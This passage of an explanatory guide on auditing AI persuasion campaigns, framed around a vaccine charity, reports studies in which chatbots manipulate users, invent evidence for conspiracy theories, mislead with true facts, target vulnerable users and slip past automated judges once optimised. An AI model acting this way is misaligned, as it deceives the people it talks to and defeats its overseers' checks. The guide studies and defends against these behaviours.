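2. It calculates h for everyone in the new trial, using what they did this winter.
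3. It subtracts the average of h in the holdout group from the average in the contacted group.

Suppose that, in the records, 70 per cent of people vaccinated one winter get vaccinated the next, compared with 20 per cent of people who weren't. If letters raise this winter's rate from 40 to 46 per cent, the index rises from 0.40 to 0.43, so the charity would predict that the letters will raise next winter's rate by 3 percentage points.

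The method mainly assumes that the letters affect next winter's vaccinations only through the short-term outcomes in the index. The prediction would be too high if the letters also annoyed some people into ignoring next year's reminder. The method also assumes that the relationship between those outcomes and later vaccination in the old records still holds. Most people in those records received no letter and may have had stronger habits than people who needed one. The charity should therefore keep part of its holdout group for a second winter and compare the prediction with what happens. It should be especially careful if it has trained a system to raise the index, since optimising for the index can break the relationship it depends on.

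### Why harms go unseen

The campaign's average result would not show harm to distrustful people, and testing for that harm takes about 3,730 of them per arm. If they make up a quarter of the charity's list but the charity cannot identify them in advance, it would need about 15,000 people per arm. It would also need a way to identify the distrustful people afterwards, such as a survey question asked before the campaign.

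A pilot with only 500 distrustful people per arm would find a significant fall less than one time in five, so staff would probably report "no significant harm". Even if the pilot's estimate were exactly right, its confidence interval would run from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 3. A better rule is to set a limit, such as a fall of 2 points, and expand the campaign only if the confidence interval excludes a fall that large. Under this rule, a test too small to detect the harm can't count as evidence of safety.

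Rare harms are even harder to measure. To detect a doubling of complaints from one person in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the charity would need about 24,000 people per arm. If none of the first 1,000 chatbot users comes to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (when there are no cases among n people, the usual 95 per cent upper limit is 3/n). At that rate, 75 people in a campaign of 25,000 would come to serious harm.

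Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If the charity tests 20 separate groups at the 5 per cent level and the letters affect none of them, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.25 per cent, but each group then needs almost twice as many people for the same chance of detecting a real effect. The charity would do better to name a few groups in advance, such as people who have never had the vaccine, and treat a surprising result in any other group as a reason for a new test. If that result suggests serious harm, the charity should pause contact with the group during the new test, because a mistaken pause does less damage than continued harm.

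### Canvassing for Obama in Wisconsin

People can also respond to persuasion by avoiding the survey that measures it. *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) analysed a campaign for Barack Obama that a liberal organisation ran in Wisconsin in October 2008. The organisation selected 56,000 voters whom its model rated as persuadable and who were each the only registered voter at their address. It randomly assigned them to eight groups of 7,000, one for each combination of canvassing, phone calls and post, including a group that received none.

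Canvassers asked voters which candidate they supported. Those who did not strongly support either then heard a ten-sentence message about the economy. The canvassers reached about 20 per cent of the people on their list and left leaflets for those who were out. Later that month, a survey firm telephoned the voters and recorded the preferences of 12,442 of them.

The survey response rate was 22.2 per cent among both the people assigned to canvassing and those not assigned to it, so comparing the overall rates would not have revealed a problem. But canvassing had changed who responded. It lowered the response rate by 3.9 points among people who had not voted in any election since 2000 and raised it by 2.9 points among those who had voted in exactly four. Bailey and colleagues suggest that infrequent voters found the visit bothersome and avoided the survey.

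An example with invented numbers shows how this creates a false effect. Suppose each arm has 500 infrequent voters, 40 per cent of whom will vote, and 500 regular voters, 90 per cent of whom will vote. Canvassing has no effect on voting but changes who answers the phone:

| | Not canvassed | Canvassed |
|---|---|---|
| Infrequent voters who respond | 110 | 90 |
| Regular voters who respond | 110 | 130 |
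| Overall response rate | 22% | 22% |
| Turnout among those who respond | 65% | 69.5% |
| True turnout in the whole arm | 65% | 65% |

The survey would wrongly show that canvassing raised turnout by 4.5 points. A smaller error of this kind occurred in Wisconsin. Canvassing appeared to raise turnout by 1.5 points among the survey's respondents (P = 0.05), but public voting records for all 56,000 people showed no significant effect (0.3 points, standard error 0.4).

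No public record shows whom people voted for, so Bailey and colleagues estimated the effect on support for Obama from the survey. Using several statistical methods to allow for the missing answers, they estimated that support fell by 1.6 to 1.9 points. Five of the eight confidence intervals they report exclude zero, and none includes a gain of more than half a point. For people who had voted in at most two of the last nine elections, one method gave a fall of 3.7 points (1.3 to 5.2).

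The evidence that canvassing reduced support is weaker than the evidence that it changed who answered the survey. All eight estimates use the same 12,442 answers, so they are not independent. The analysis also counted undecided people as not supporting Obama, so a voter who became less willing to state a preference would look like a lost supporter. Still, the results make a substantial benefit unlikely. Other audiences might react differently, because the people studied lived in single-voter households in a contested state and had probably heard similar messages many times.

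The canvassers' script also had them ask people for their preference again at the end of the conversation. If the organisation had counted changes between the two answers, it would have left out everyone who shut the door and had no comparison group. A chatbot's closing question likewise leaves out everyone who quits the conversation early and provides no comparison group.

To guard against this bias, the charity should survey people before and after the campaign, and compare response rates within groups as well as overall. It can also calculate the best and worst results that the missing answers allow. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with a method called Lee bounds, which removes the highest or lowest answers from the arm with more responses until the rates match, and they still found that AI was ahead. But the method assumes that contact changes people's willingness to respond in only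 one direction. In Wisconsin the overall rates already matched, so Lee bounds would have removed nothing and missed the bias.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

An effect measured well in an experiment may not hold in ordinary life. Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

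Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation changed them by 0.36, over ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The estimated covert effect, 0.034 standard deviations, is small and uncertain. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of roughly 0.04 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce that error, but the experiment was probably still too imprecise to distinguish the effect from zero. It provides much better evidence that covert persuasion had far less effect than the open conversation.

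### Whether experiments overstate the risk

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world.

Figures from one campaign firm support Simon's point that a campaign must first win people's attention. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the firm sent over 3 million text messages before the 2026 US midterm elections, which led to over 35,000 conversations with its AI agents. If every text went to a different voter, about 1.2 per cent of those voters had a conversation. Even if one in ten of those conversations persuaded a voter, support among everyone texted would rise by only about 0.12 percentage points. A trial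 would need about 2.7 million people per arm to detect a rise that small from 40 per cent support.

The same calculation weakens Tadepalli's argument, because an effect too small for most experiments to detect would not be visible in an election result either. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million on AI-generated adverts before the midterms, which the Democrats won. There was no holdout group, so nobody can say whether the Republicans would have done better or worse without the adverts. The adverts also do not test the effect of conversations, which are the focus of most concern about persuasive chatbots.

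Kalla's result may also mean that the two kinds of experiment test different uses of AI. His covert chatbot had to wait for one economic policy to come up and then argue against what the user already thought. A chatbot may have far more influence when someone comes to it for help with a decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book to keep, and 61.2 per cent of those who talked to a chatbot that was free to promote sponsored books chose a sponsored one. The share was much lower when the researchers only placed sponsored books among the options. This shows that persuasion can be effective without being open, but covert political persuasion may not work as well, because most people care less about which book they choose than about their political views.

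Ordinary chatbots may also strengthen people's existing opinions, an effect that Kalla's experiment did not test. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a preliminary study in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions. When ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was on, its answers moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers measured the slant of the answers and did not test whether it changed anyone's views. An experiment designed to change people's opinions could easily miss a chatbot's tendency to strengthen them.

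Both readings are compatible with the data. Paid experiments give good estimates of how a conversation affects people who agree to have one, but a campaign's total effect also depends on how many people agree. The evidence supports Kalla's reading for political chatbots that most people would ignore, but is less reassuring about assistants that people already consult when they shop or look for health advice.

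The charity can measure the two parts separately. Suppose it invites 25,000 people to use its chatbot and 4 per cent of them, or 1,000, open it. If a conversation raised a person's chance of vaccination from 40 to 50 per cent, the average effect on everyone invited would be only 0.4 points, too small for this campaign to detect. But if the charity randomly gave half of the 1,000 the chatbot and the other half a simple page of clinic times, each group would have 500 people, more than the 384 or so needed to detect a 10-point difference. It could then multiply the result by the share of people who open the chatbot. This would still miss anyone whom the invitation put off, so the charity should also keep a group that gets no invitation.

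## Auditing messages and models for unintended tactics

A trial may show that the charity's chatbot raised vaccinations by 3 percentage points, but it can't show how. The chatbot might have told visitors where the clinic was, or told frightened people that flu kills one patient in ten. To find out, the charity has to examine what the chatbot wrote and how it behaved, for instance whether it kept arguing after a visitor said no. Staff cannot read every conversation, so they label a sample by hand and use an automated judge for the rest.

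### The audit step by step

1. Staff write a list of unwanted tactics, with a definition, an example and a near miss for each.
2. Two people separately label a random sample of messages, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's.
3. The judge labels the same messages, and staff count its errors.
4. The judge scores every saved version of the model on the same set of opening messages from users.
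5. Staff compare each version with the one from before optimisation.
6. They break the results down by type of user.

Borderline examples help people judge messages consistently. "Flu is more dangerous at your age" is a relevant fact for a man of 80, while "your grandchildren will know you didn't bother" is an appeal to guilt. The charity could start from the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues chose with help from outside experts: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It would add false claims, posing as a nurse, and conduct that no single message reveals, such as contacting someone five times in a week.

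Wei and colleagues labelled strategies throughout training, so they could see fabrication increase. A charity that audits only the final version of a model may find a problem without knowing which update to undo.

Testing the model before optimisation shows which tactics it already uses. In public policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues found at least one of the eight cues in 8.8 per cent of replies from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although its instructions gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive. Staff should compare each update with the original version rather than with the previous update. If a tactic spreads by half a percentage point with each update, no single increase will look alarming, but the rate will rise from 2 to 6 per cent in eight updates.

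### Whether the labels are right

An auditor who tests a judge only on clear examples can overestimate its accuracy. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was 94.8 per cent accurate on clear examples, which two to five outside experts had labelled. They also tested it on replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so many were borderline and none were obviously innocent. On these, the judge matched the human labels only 57.3 per cent of the time.

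The researchers also asked experts to label a few of the difficult replies. The experts agreed slightly more with the judge (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) than with laypeople (−0.046), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople do. But both figures are close to zero, so it is at least as likely that the definitions were too vague for hard cases. The charity should check how well its two labellers agree before it tests the judge, and rewrite any definition they cannot apply consistently.

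Judges are also better at yes-or-no questions than at grading. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to persuade at a set intensity and asked a judge to estimate it. On a 100-point scale, the judge did little better than chance and kept choosing certain values, such as 85. The charity should therefore ask its judge whether a message contains a given tactic rather than how manipulative it is.

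### Correcting the judge's count

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of bad messages that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable messages that it passes. Suppose the charity's judge has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and that optimisation triples the true rate of bad messages from 2 to 6 per cent:

| Per 1,000 messages | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
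|---|---|---|
| Bad messages | 20 | 60 |
| Bad messages flagged | 18 | 54 |
| Acceptable messages flagged | 49 | 47 |
| Rate the judge reports | 6.7% | 10.1% |

If the number of unacceptable messages tripled, staff would see the number of flagged messages rise by only about half. Nearly all the messages are acceptable, and the judge wrongly flags one in 20 of those, so false alarms hide much of the increase.

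*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If p is the rate the judge reports, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity, the estimated true rate is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the two versions of the chatbot, this gives

before: (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.02

after: (0.101 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.06.

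*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by writing the reported rate as the sum of correct and false flags, p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), and solving for θ.

The charity has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from its hand-labelled messages, and small errors in specificity matter a lot when bad messages are rare. If it measured specificity on 200 acceptable messages, the uncertainty in that estimate alone would give the corrected rate of 2 per cent a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. With 2,000 acceptable messages, that would fall to about 0.6 points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes this uncertainty in a confidence interval by redrawing its data and the judge's error rates at random 10,000 times, applying the correction each time, and taking the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

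A comparison between versions is more secure than either rate alone, because an error in the specificity shifts both estimates by about the same amount. But this holds only if the judge makes the same errors on both versions, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. Optimisation can break it. Suppose the trained chatbot phrases its bad messages more subtly, and the judge now catches only 30 per cent of them. With a true rate of 6 per cent, the judge would report

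0.3 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.065, or 6.5 per cent,

which is lower than the 6.7 per cent before optimisation. The problem would have tripled while the audit showed a slight improvement. Staff should therefore label a fresh sample from any version they plan to release, especially if the same judge supplied penalties during training.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers a method that starts from a sample of messages checked by staff. Suppose staff find a tactic in 3 per cent of 1,000 messages, and the judge flags 7.5 per cent of those messages but only 6.7 per cent of the full 50,000. The tactic is then probably more common in the sample than in the full set, so the method lowers the 3 per cent estimate by a fraction of the 0.8-point difference, set to make the estimate least noisy.

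If a judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate from its reported rate. With the figures above, a reported rate of zero would give a true rate of minus 5.9 per cent, which is impossible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch in which the judge flagged nothing, from AI agents that handled transactions for real customers, where the judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that a zero from the judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people have also labelled some of the conversations.

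### How large a rise should raise an alarm

Hand labels avoid the judge's errors, but they still vary by chance. Suppose staff label 1,000 messages from each new version, and the normal rate of a tactic is 2 per cent. The standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points.

An alarm set three standard errors above normal would go off at about 3.3 per cent, which means 34 bad messages or more instead of the expected 20. The chance that it goes off depends on the true rate:

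| True rate in the new version | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | about 1 in 400 |
| 3% | about 1 in 4 |
| 4% | about 85% |
| 6% | nearly certain |

This alarm would almost always catch a tripling but usually miss a 50% increase. To catch smaller increases, staff have to label more messages or accept more false alarms.

The calculation treats the normal rate as known. If that rate is estimated from another sample of 1,000 messages, chance affects both samples, and the threshold should be about 3.9 per cent.

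A threshold suits tactics that the charity can tolerate occasionally, such as a clumsy appeal to urgency. But staff should stop the chatbot and investigate after one confirmed case of it posing as a nurse.

### Users whom a random sample misses

Akbulut and colleagues did not look specifically at vulnerable people, and an ordinary audit can easily overlook them too. If 2 per cent of the charity's visitors are susceptible to a tactic, the chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations include none of them is

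0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

If 2 per cent of conversations are with susceptible visitors, a random sample of 149 has a less than 5 per cent chance of including none of them. But one or two such conversations are too few to establish a pattern, and a random sample would need about 5,000 to include 100 of them.

The overall rate can hide the problem even in a large sample. Suppose the chatbot learns to use a tactic in half of its messages to susceptible visitors, while the rate for everyone else stays at 2 per cent. The overall rate becomes

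0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.96%,

which is below the alarm at 3.3 per cent. Chatbots in the experiments by Williams and colleagues learned to target a minority of exactly this size.

The charity can oversample conversations in which visitors mention a bereavement, living alone or a fear of needles, along with those with the highest ratings. It should report each group's results separately. To estimate the overall rate, it has to weight each group by its true share of visitors, as in the calculation above.

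Visitors' reactions can also help staff choose which conversations to read. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) provides labels for how people respond to a manipulative assistant, ranging from a short "okay" to asking whether it has a hidden agenda. A direct accusation is a good reason to read the whole conversation. Silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could barely tell which partners had given them inaccurate claims.

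Before release, there are no real visitors to sample, so staff or a language model can play **test personas**, invented users with set characteristics. These work best in pairs that differ in one detail. If two personas ask the same question about side effects, but one has recently lost her husband, any consistent difference in the replies is worth investigating. Some of the details tested should seem irrelevant, because a chatbot can learn to use even a favourite colour as a cue.

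A model may behave differently with simulated users than with real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a goal without telling it to manipulate, it used manipulative cues in 22.3 per cent of replies to simulated users and 8.8 per cent of replies to people. The charity can use simulated users to compare versions or types of user, but should not treat the rates as forecasts of what will happen with real users.

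### Tests of willingness and tests of success

A charity that rents a model can learn something from published evaluations, provided it distinguishes how readily a model uses a tactic from how well the tactic works. Kowal and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI and several universities, measured the former with their Attempt to Persuade Eval. It gives a model one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to support for terrorism, and tells it to persuade a simulated user who initially disagrees. A judge then decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of 15 manipulation strategies, also uses simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues describe Google DeepMind experiments with human participants that measured both how readily a model used tactics and how well they worked.

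| | Kowal and colleagues | *CogManip* | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener | Simulated | Simulated | 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India |
| Models compared | 10 | 13 | 1 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| What it measures | Attempts to persuade when told to | Manipulative strategies over several turns | Manipulative cues, beliefs and small real choices |
| Main blind spots | Tactics nobody asked for; effects on people | Effects on people; strategies too subtle for the judge | Vulnerable people; serious consequences; voice and video |

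Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused to give direct help with any of 100 clearly harmful acts, but when told to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 cases. Sponsors may therefore learn little about how a model behaves as a persuader from its supplier's figures on refusing harmful requests. The model used to judge whether GPT-4o had attempted persuasion agreed with human labels 84 per cent of the time, and replacing it with any of four other models changed GPT-4o's rate of attempts on harmful topics by at most 14 percentage points.

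This test cannot show whether the charity's chatbot will manipulate people on its own initiative, because it explicitly orders the model to persuade. It also counts an honest argument as an attempt. All the models tried to persuade on every harmless topic, as they should have. *CogManip* is more relevant to the charity's question because it tests for particular strategies. It found that risk differed significantly across scenarios and strategies, so a single overall score for a model could hide the one tactic that matters to a sponsor.

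To study whether chatbots succeeded in changing beliefs, Akbulut and colleagues gave one group of participants a chatbot instructed to use manipulative cues and another group one that had only a goal. A third group read cards that presented one side more favourably. The table covers participants who began neutral or already leaned towards the side that the chatbot or cards favoured. It shows how many became much more convinced, meaning that their belief moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the extreme.

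| Topic | Told to use manipulative cues | Given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health | 59% | 50% | 58% |

In public policy, telling the chatbot to manipulate raised the share of replies with manipulative cues from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent but hardly changed the outcome. That pattern may not hold for a health charity. In a choice between two food supplements, 55 per cent of participants who initially preferred the one not being promoted switched after talking to the chatbot told to manipulate, compared with 41 per cent for the chatbot given only a goal and 46 per cent for the cards.

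Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we don't know whether cues caused the difference in the health conversations. The supplements were fictitious and the stakes small. The results also varied by country, with India differing from Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The charity should therefore test its chatbot on its own topic and in its own country.

Both measurements matter to the charity. Trying to frighten someone is wrong even if it fails, and the same attempt might succeed with someone else. A successful conversation without a listed cue may have used a tactic nobody thought to list. Google DeepMind (2026) says it now tests its models for harmful manipulation, and that its safety framework includes an exploratory threshold for models that could cause severe harm in this way.

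### Testing a safeguard

Once an audit finds a problem, the charity may add a safeguard, such as an instruction to use only accurate information. It then needs to know whether the safeguard reduces the harm and whether the chatbot still does its job.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured both in experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. The first three experiments used different forms of GPT-4o. An automated fact-checker with web access scored the chatbot's claims out of 100, and the table counts those below 40 as false.

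| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | False claims when arguing for it | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 |
| Standard safeguards | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 |
| Standard safeguards and an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 |

OpenAI's own safeguards made no significant difference. With or without them, the model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations. The added instruction cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds but barely reduced the effect of arguing against one.

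The instruction worked partly by changing which side the chatbot took. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it should have promoted the theory, it did not, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, and a rough calculation from these figures suggests that it still rose by about 7.8 points in the rest. So a little over half of the improvement came from weaker arguments, and the remainder from the chatbot's failure to promote the theory.

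These results should reassure a sponsor with a sound case. When the facts supported the chatbot's position, restricting it to accurate claims made it little or no less persuasive. The penalties in Wei and colleagues' courtroom study did reduce persuasiveness, but the prosecutors had to try to win even when the evidence was weak.

Costello and colleagues recruited participants separately for each experiment, so differences between the groups could have affected the comparison, although the change is probably too large for that to explain it. The charity can avoid this problem by running a single trial that randomly assigns visitors to a chatbot with or without the safeguard. It should withhold the safeguard only if the unprotected version is safe enough to show people, and otherwise use test personas. The trial should record how often the chatbot still does its job, how often it uses unwanted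 tactics, and how it affects visitors. The charity needs to repeat the test after any further training on persuasion, because written rules lost most of their effect in the courtroom once training rewarded belief shift.

Safeguards also differ between suppliers. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence:

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
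|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, which shows that a capable model can resist such an instruction. Among the three models that mostly complied, the one with the fewest false claims had the largest effect, so the share of false claims is a poor guide to how much a chatbot will mislead people. These results apply only to the versions tested.

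An audit may also find that a released chatbot has already misled visitors. In the first two experiments, a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The charity should therefore keep a way to contact the chatbot's users, though a correction weeks later might work less well than an immediate one.

### What an accuracy check misses

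The chatbot instructed to be accurate still increased belief in theories that were overwhelmingly false. Its false claims do not explain the whole effect. In Costello and colleagues' first three experiments, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Most of what the chatbot said was true, but it misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which the researchers call **paltering**.

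A vaccine chatbot can do the same in a good cause. Suppose the vaccine lowers a healthy adult's risk of flu from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. "The vaccine halves your risk" is true, and so is "a man of your age died of flu here last winter". Someone who hears both may think the danger is far greater than it is. A fact-checker that rates one claim at a time, as Hackenburg and colleagues' did, would pass both statements. It would also miss an appeal to guilt, which may contain no factual claim, and a chatbot's persistence in arguing after a visitor has said no.

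Staff can check for selective claims by listing the facts that a fair account of each topic needs, such as the size of the risk, common side effects and who should see a doctor first. They then compare how often the trained chatbot and the original version omit each fact. This can reveal that the chatbot gradually stopped mentioning side effects during training, even if its accuracy stayed at 99 per cent.

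The charity can also test what people believe after using the chatbot. It could randomly give some visitors the chatbot and others a plain page of facts, then ask both groups how many out of 100 people like them would catch flu without the vaccine. If the right answer is 2, and visitors who read the page say 3 on average while those who used the chatbot say 30, the chatbot has misled its users, even if every sentence it wrote was true.

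## Rules, responsibilities and the decision to stop

An audit may find that the charity's chatbot exaggerates the danger of flu, but the finding changes nothing unless somebody has the authority to switch the chatbot off. The staff and contractors best placed to notice a problem often gain when bookings go up. Regulators and researchers have less to gain, but they rarely see the messages and almost never see the holdout data.

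### What the charity writes down before launch

Before the first letter goes out, the trustees should approve a one-page statement of the goal, the measured objective and the guardrail measures, with a limit and an owner for each:

| What the charity tracks | Limit | Owner | What the owner does at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra vaccinations (the goal) | Confidence interval rules out a rise of 2 points | Statistician | Recommends ending the campaign |
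| Bookings (the measured objective) | None | Campaign manager | Nothing, since high bookings can't excuse a breach elsewhere |
| Unwanted tactics in a labelled sample | 34 messages in 1,000 | Clinical adviser | Restores the previous version |
| Chatbot poses as a nurse | One confirmed case | Clinical adviser | Switches the chatbot off |
| Vaccinations among distrustful people | Confidence interval includes a fall of 2 points | Statistician | Blocks any expansion to that group |
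| Complaints | Twice the usual rate | Head of supporter care | Pauses the message that caused them |

Only the campaign manager's pay may depend on bookings. The same rule should apply to contractors. An agency that earns a fee per booking and also labels the messages loses money whenever it finds a bad one.

The trustees should set the limits in advance because staff will find reasons to raise them once bookings are climbing. OpenAI let good user ratings outweigh its testers' doubts when it released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

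Each owner should be able to pause the system without asking anyone, but restarting it should require the trustees' approval. A mistaken restart does more damage than a mistaken pause. Large developers give their safety staff less power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

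The charity also needs a log of every change, with its date, its purpose and who approved it. The log should include changes that others made, such as a supplier's model update or a new default on an advertising platform. Suppose false claims become more common on 12 November. If the log shows that the supplier updated the model on the 10th and the charity's staff rewrote the chatbot's instructions on the 11th, staff can test the two changes separately.

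Finally, an outside reviewer should recalculate the campaign's effect from the original data. The reviewer needs to see who was in the holdout group, what happened to each person, the messages and the log, with names removed. A summary is not enough, because staff may have left out people who never opened the letter. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines independence in a way the charity could adopt, requiring that the outsider have no financial, operational or management dependence on the organisation and be free to reach its own conclusions. A small charity might ask a university statistician, or exchange reviews with another charity. The reviewer should report to the trustees rather than to the campaign manager.

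### Bookings up, vaccinations flat, complaints doubled

Suppose the system has learned from bookings and produced a new letter. Staff send it to a random half of the 25,000 people on the list and send the old letter to the other half. By early December, they have these results:

| | Old letter | New letter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Booked through the link | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Vaccinated | 44.0% | 44.1% |
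| Complaints | 12 | 25 |

The rise in bookings shows only that the system is good at increasing bookings, as it was built to do, and doesn't justify anything by itself.

Given the vaccination figures, the charity should stop using bookings to choose letters. The difference in vaccination rates between the letters is 0.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −1.1 to 1.3. If every extra booking had led to an extra vaccination, the difference would have been 2.5 points, so at most about half of them did. The rest may have come from people who would otherwise have walked into a pharmacy, or who booked and never went.

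This comparison doesn't show whether either letter works, so the charity also needs to look at the holdout group. If 40 per cent of that group got vaccinated, both letters seem to have added about 4 points, and the campaign should continue with the old one. If the figure was 44 per cent, the campaign may have achieved nothing, but a holdout group of 530 people is too small to be sure, since its confidence interval would extend about 4 points either way. To rule out a useful rise of 2 points, the charity would have needed a holdout group of about 2,600 people.

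The complaints are weaker evidence than they look, because if both letters were equally annoying, 37 complaints would still split at least this unevenly about 5 per cent of the time. But they have reached the limit, and staff will learn more from spending an afternoon reading them than from the count. If several people quote the same false sentence, the charity should send a correction to everyone who got the new letter. If many of the people complaining are recently bereaved, staff should check how the model selected recipients. If they all received the letter twice, the mailing list needs fixing.

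Together, the results justify withdrawing the new letter that day, because it has no measurable benefit to outweigh even a doubtful harm. They do not justify ending the whole campaign, and certainly not running the new letter until the difference in complaints becomes significant.

The decision would be harder if the new letter had raised vaccinations by 2 points. The charity would then compare 250 extra vaccinations with 13 extra complaints, and it might reasonably keep the letter if the complaints were about its tone. If the letter had invented a local outbreak, the charity would still have to withdraw it, because it decided before launch not to use false claims to increase vaccinations.

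### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act prohibits a few uses of AI outright. One prohibition, Article 5(1)(a), covers manipulation and has applied since February 2025. It can reach organisations outside the EU if people in the EU receive their system's output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in draft that month, divide it into four conditions:

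1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

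All four conditions must hold, and the Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission applies five conditions, although it lists four.

The words "or the effect" extend the rule to systems whose sponsors meant no harm. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a system can break the rule without anyone intending it, by learning manipulation from its training data (citing Carroll and colleagues) or by gaming human feedback (citing Skalse and colleagues, among others). The guidelines also cover deception that a system learns through reinforcement because it improves performance, as happened with Wei and colleagues' prosecutors.

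There are two exceptions. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" does not count if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A chatbot that happens to get facts wrong may also be exempt if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor used for sensitive subjects. The Commission's examples of sensitive subjects are health, education and elections, so a vaccine chatbot could hardly qualify for this exception.

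True statements can also break the rule. The Commission takes guidance from EU consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. The rule could therefore cover a vaccine chatbot that uses true statements to mislead people.

Most persuasion systems will fall outside the prohibition because they do not meet the fourth condition, that the harm be significant. Authorities should consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, and how vulnerable the people affected are. The Commission's example of a system that is not prohibited is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to health is larger. By the same reasoning, a charity that frightened healthy adults into a safe vaccination would probably not break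 this law, although it would have done what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm. The charity's own list of things to refuse is therefore stricter than Article 5.

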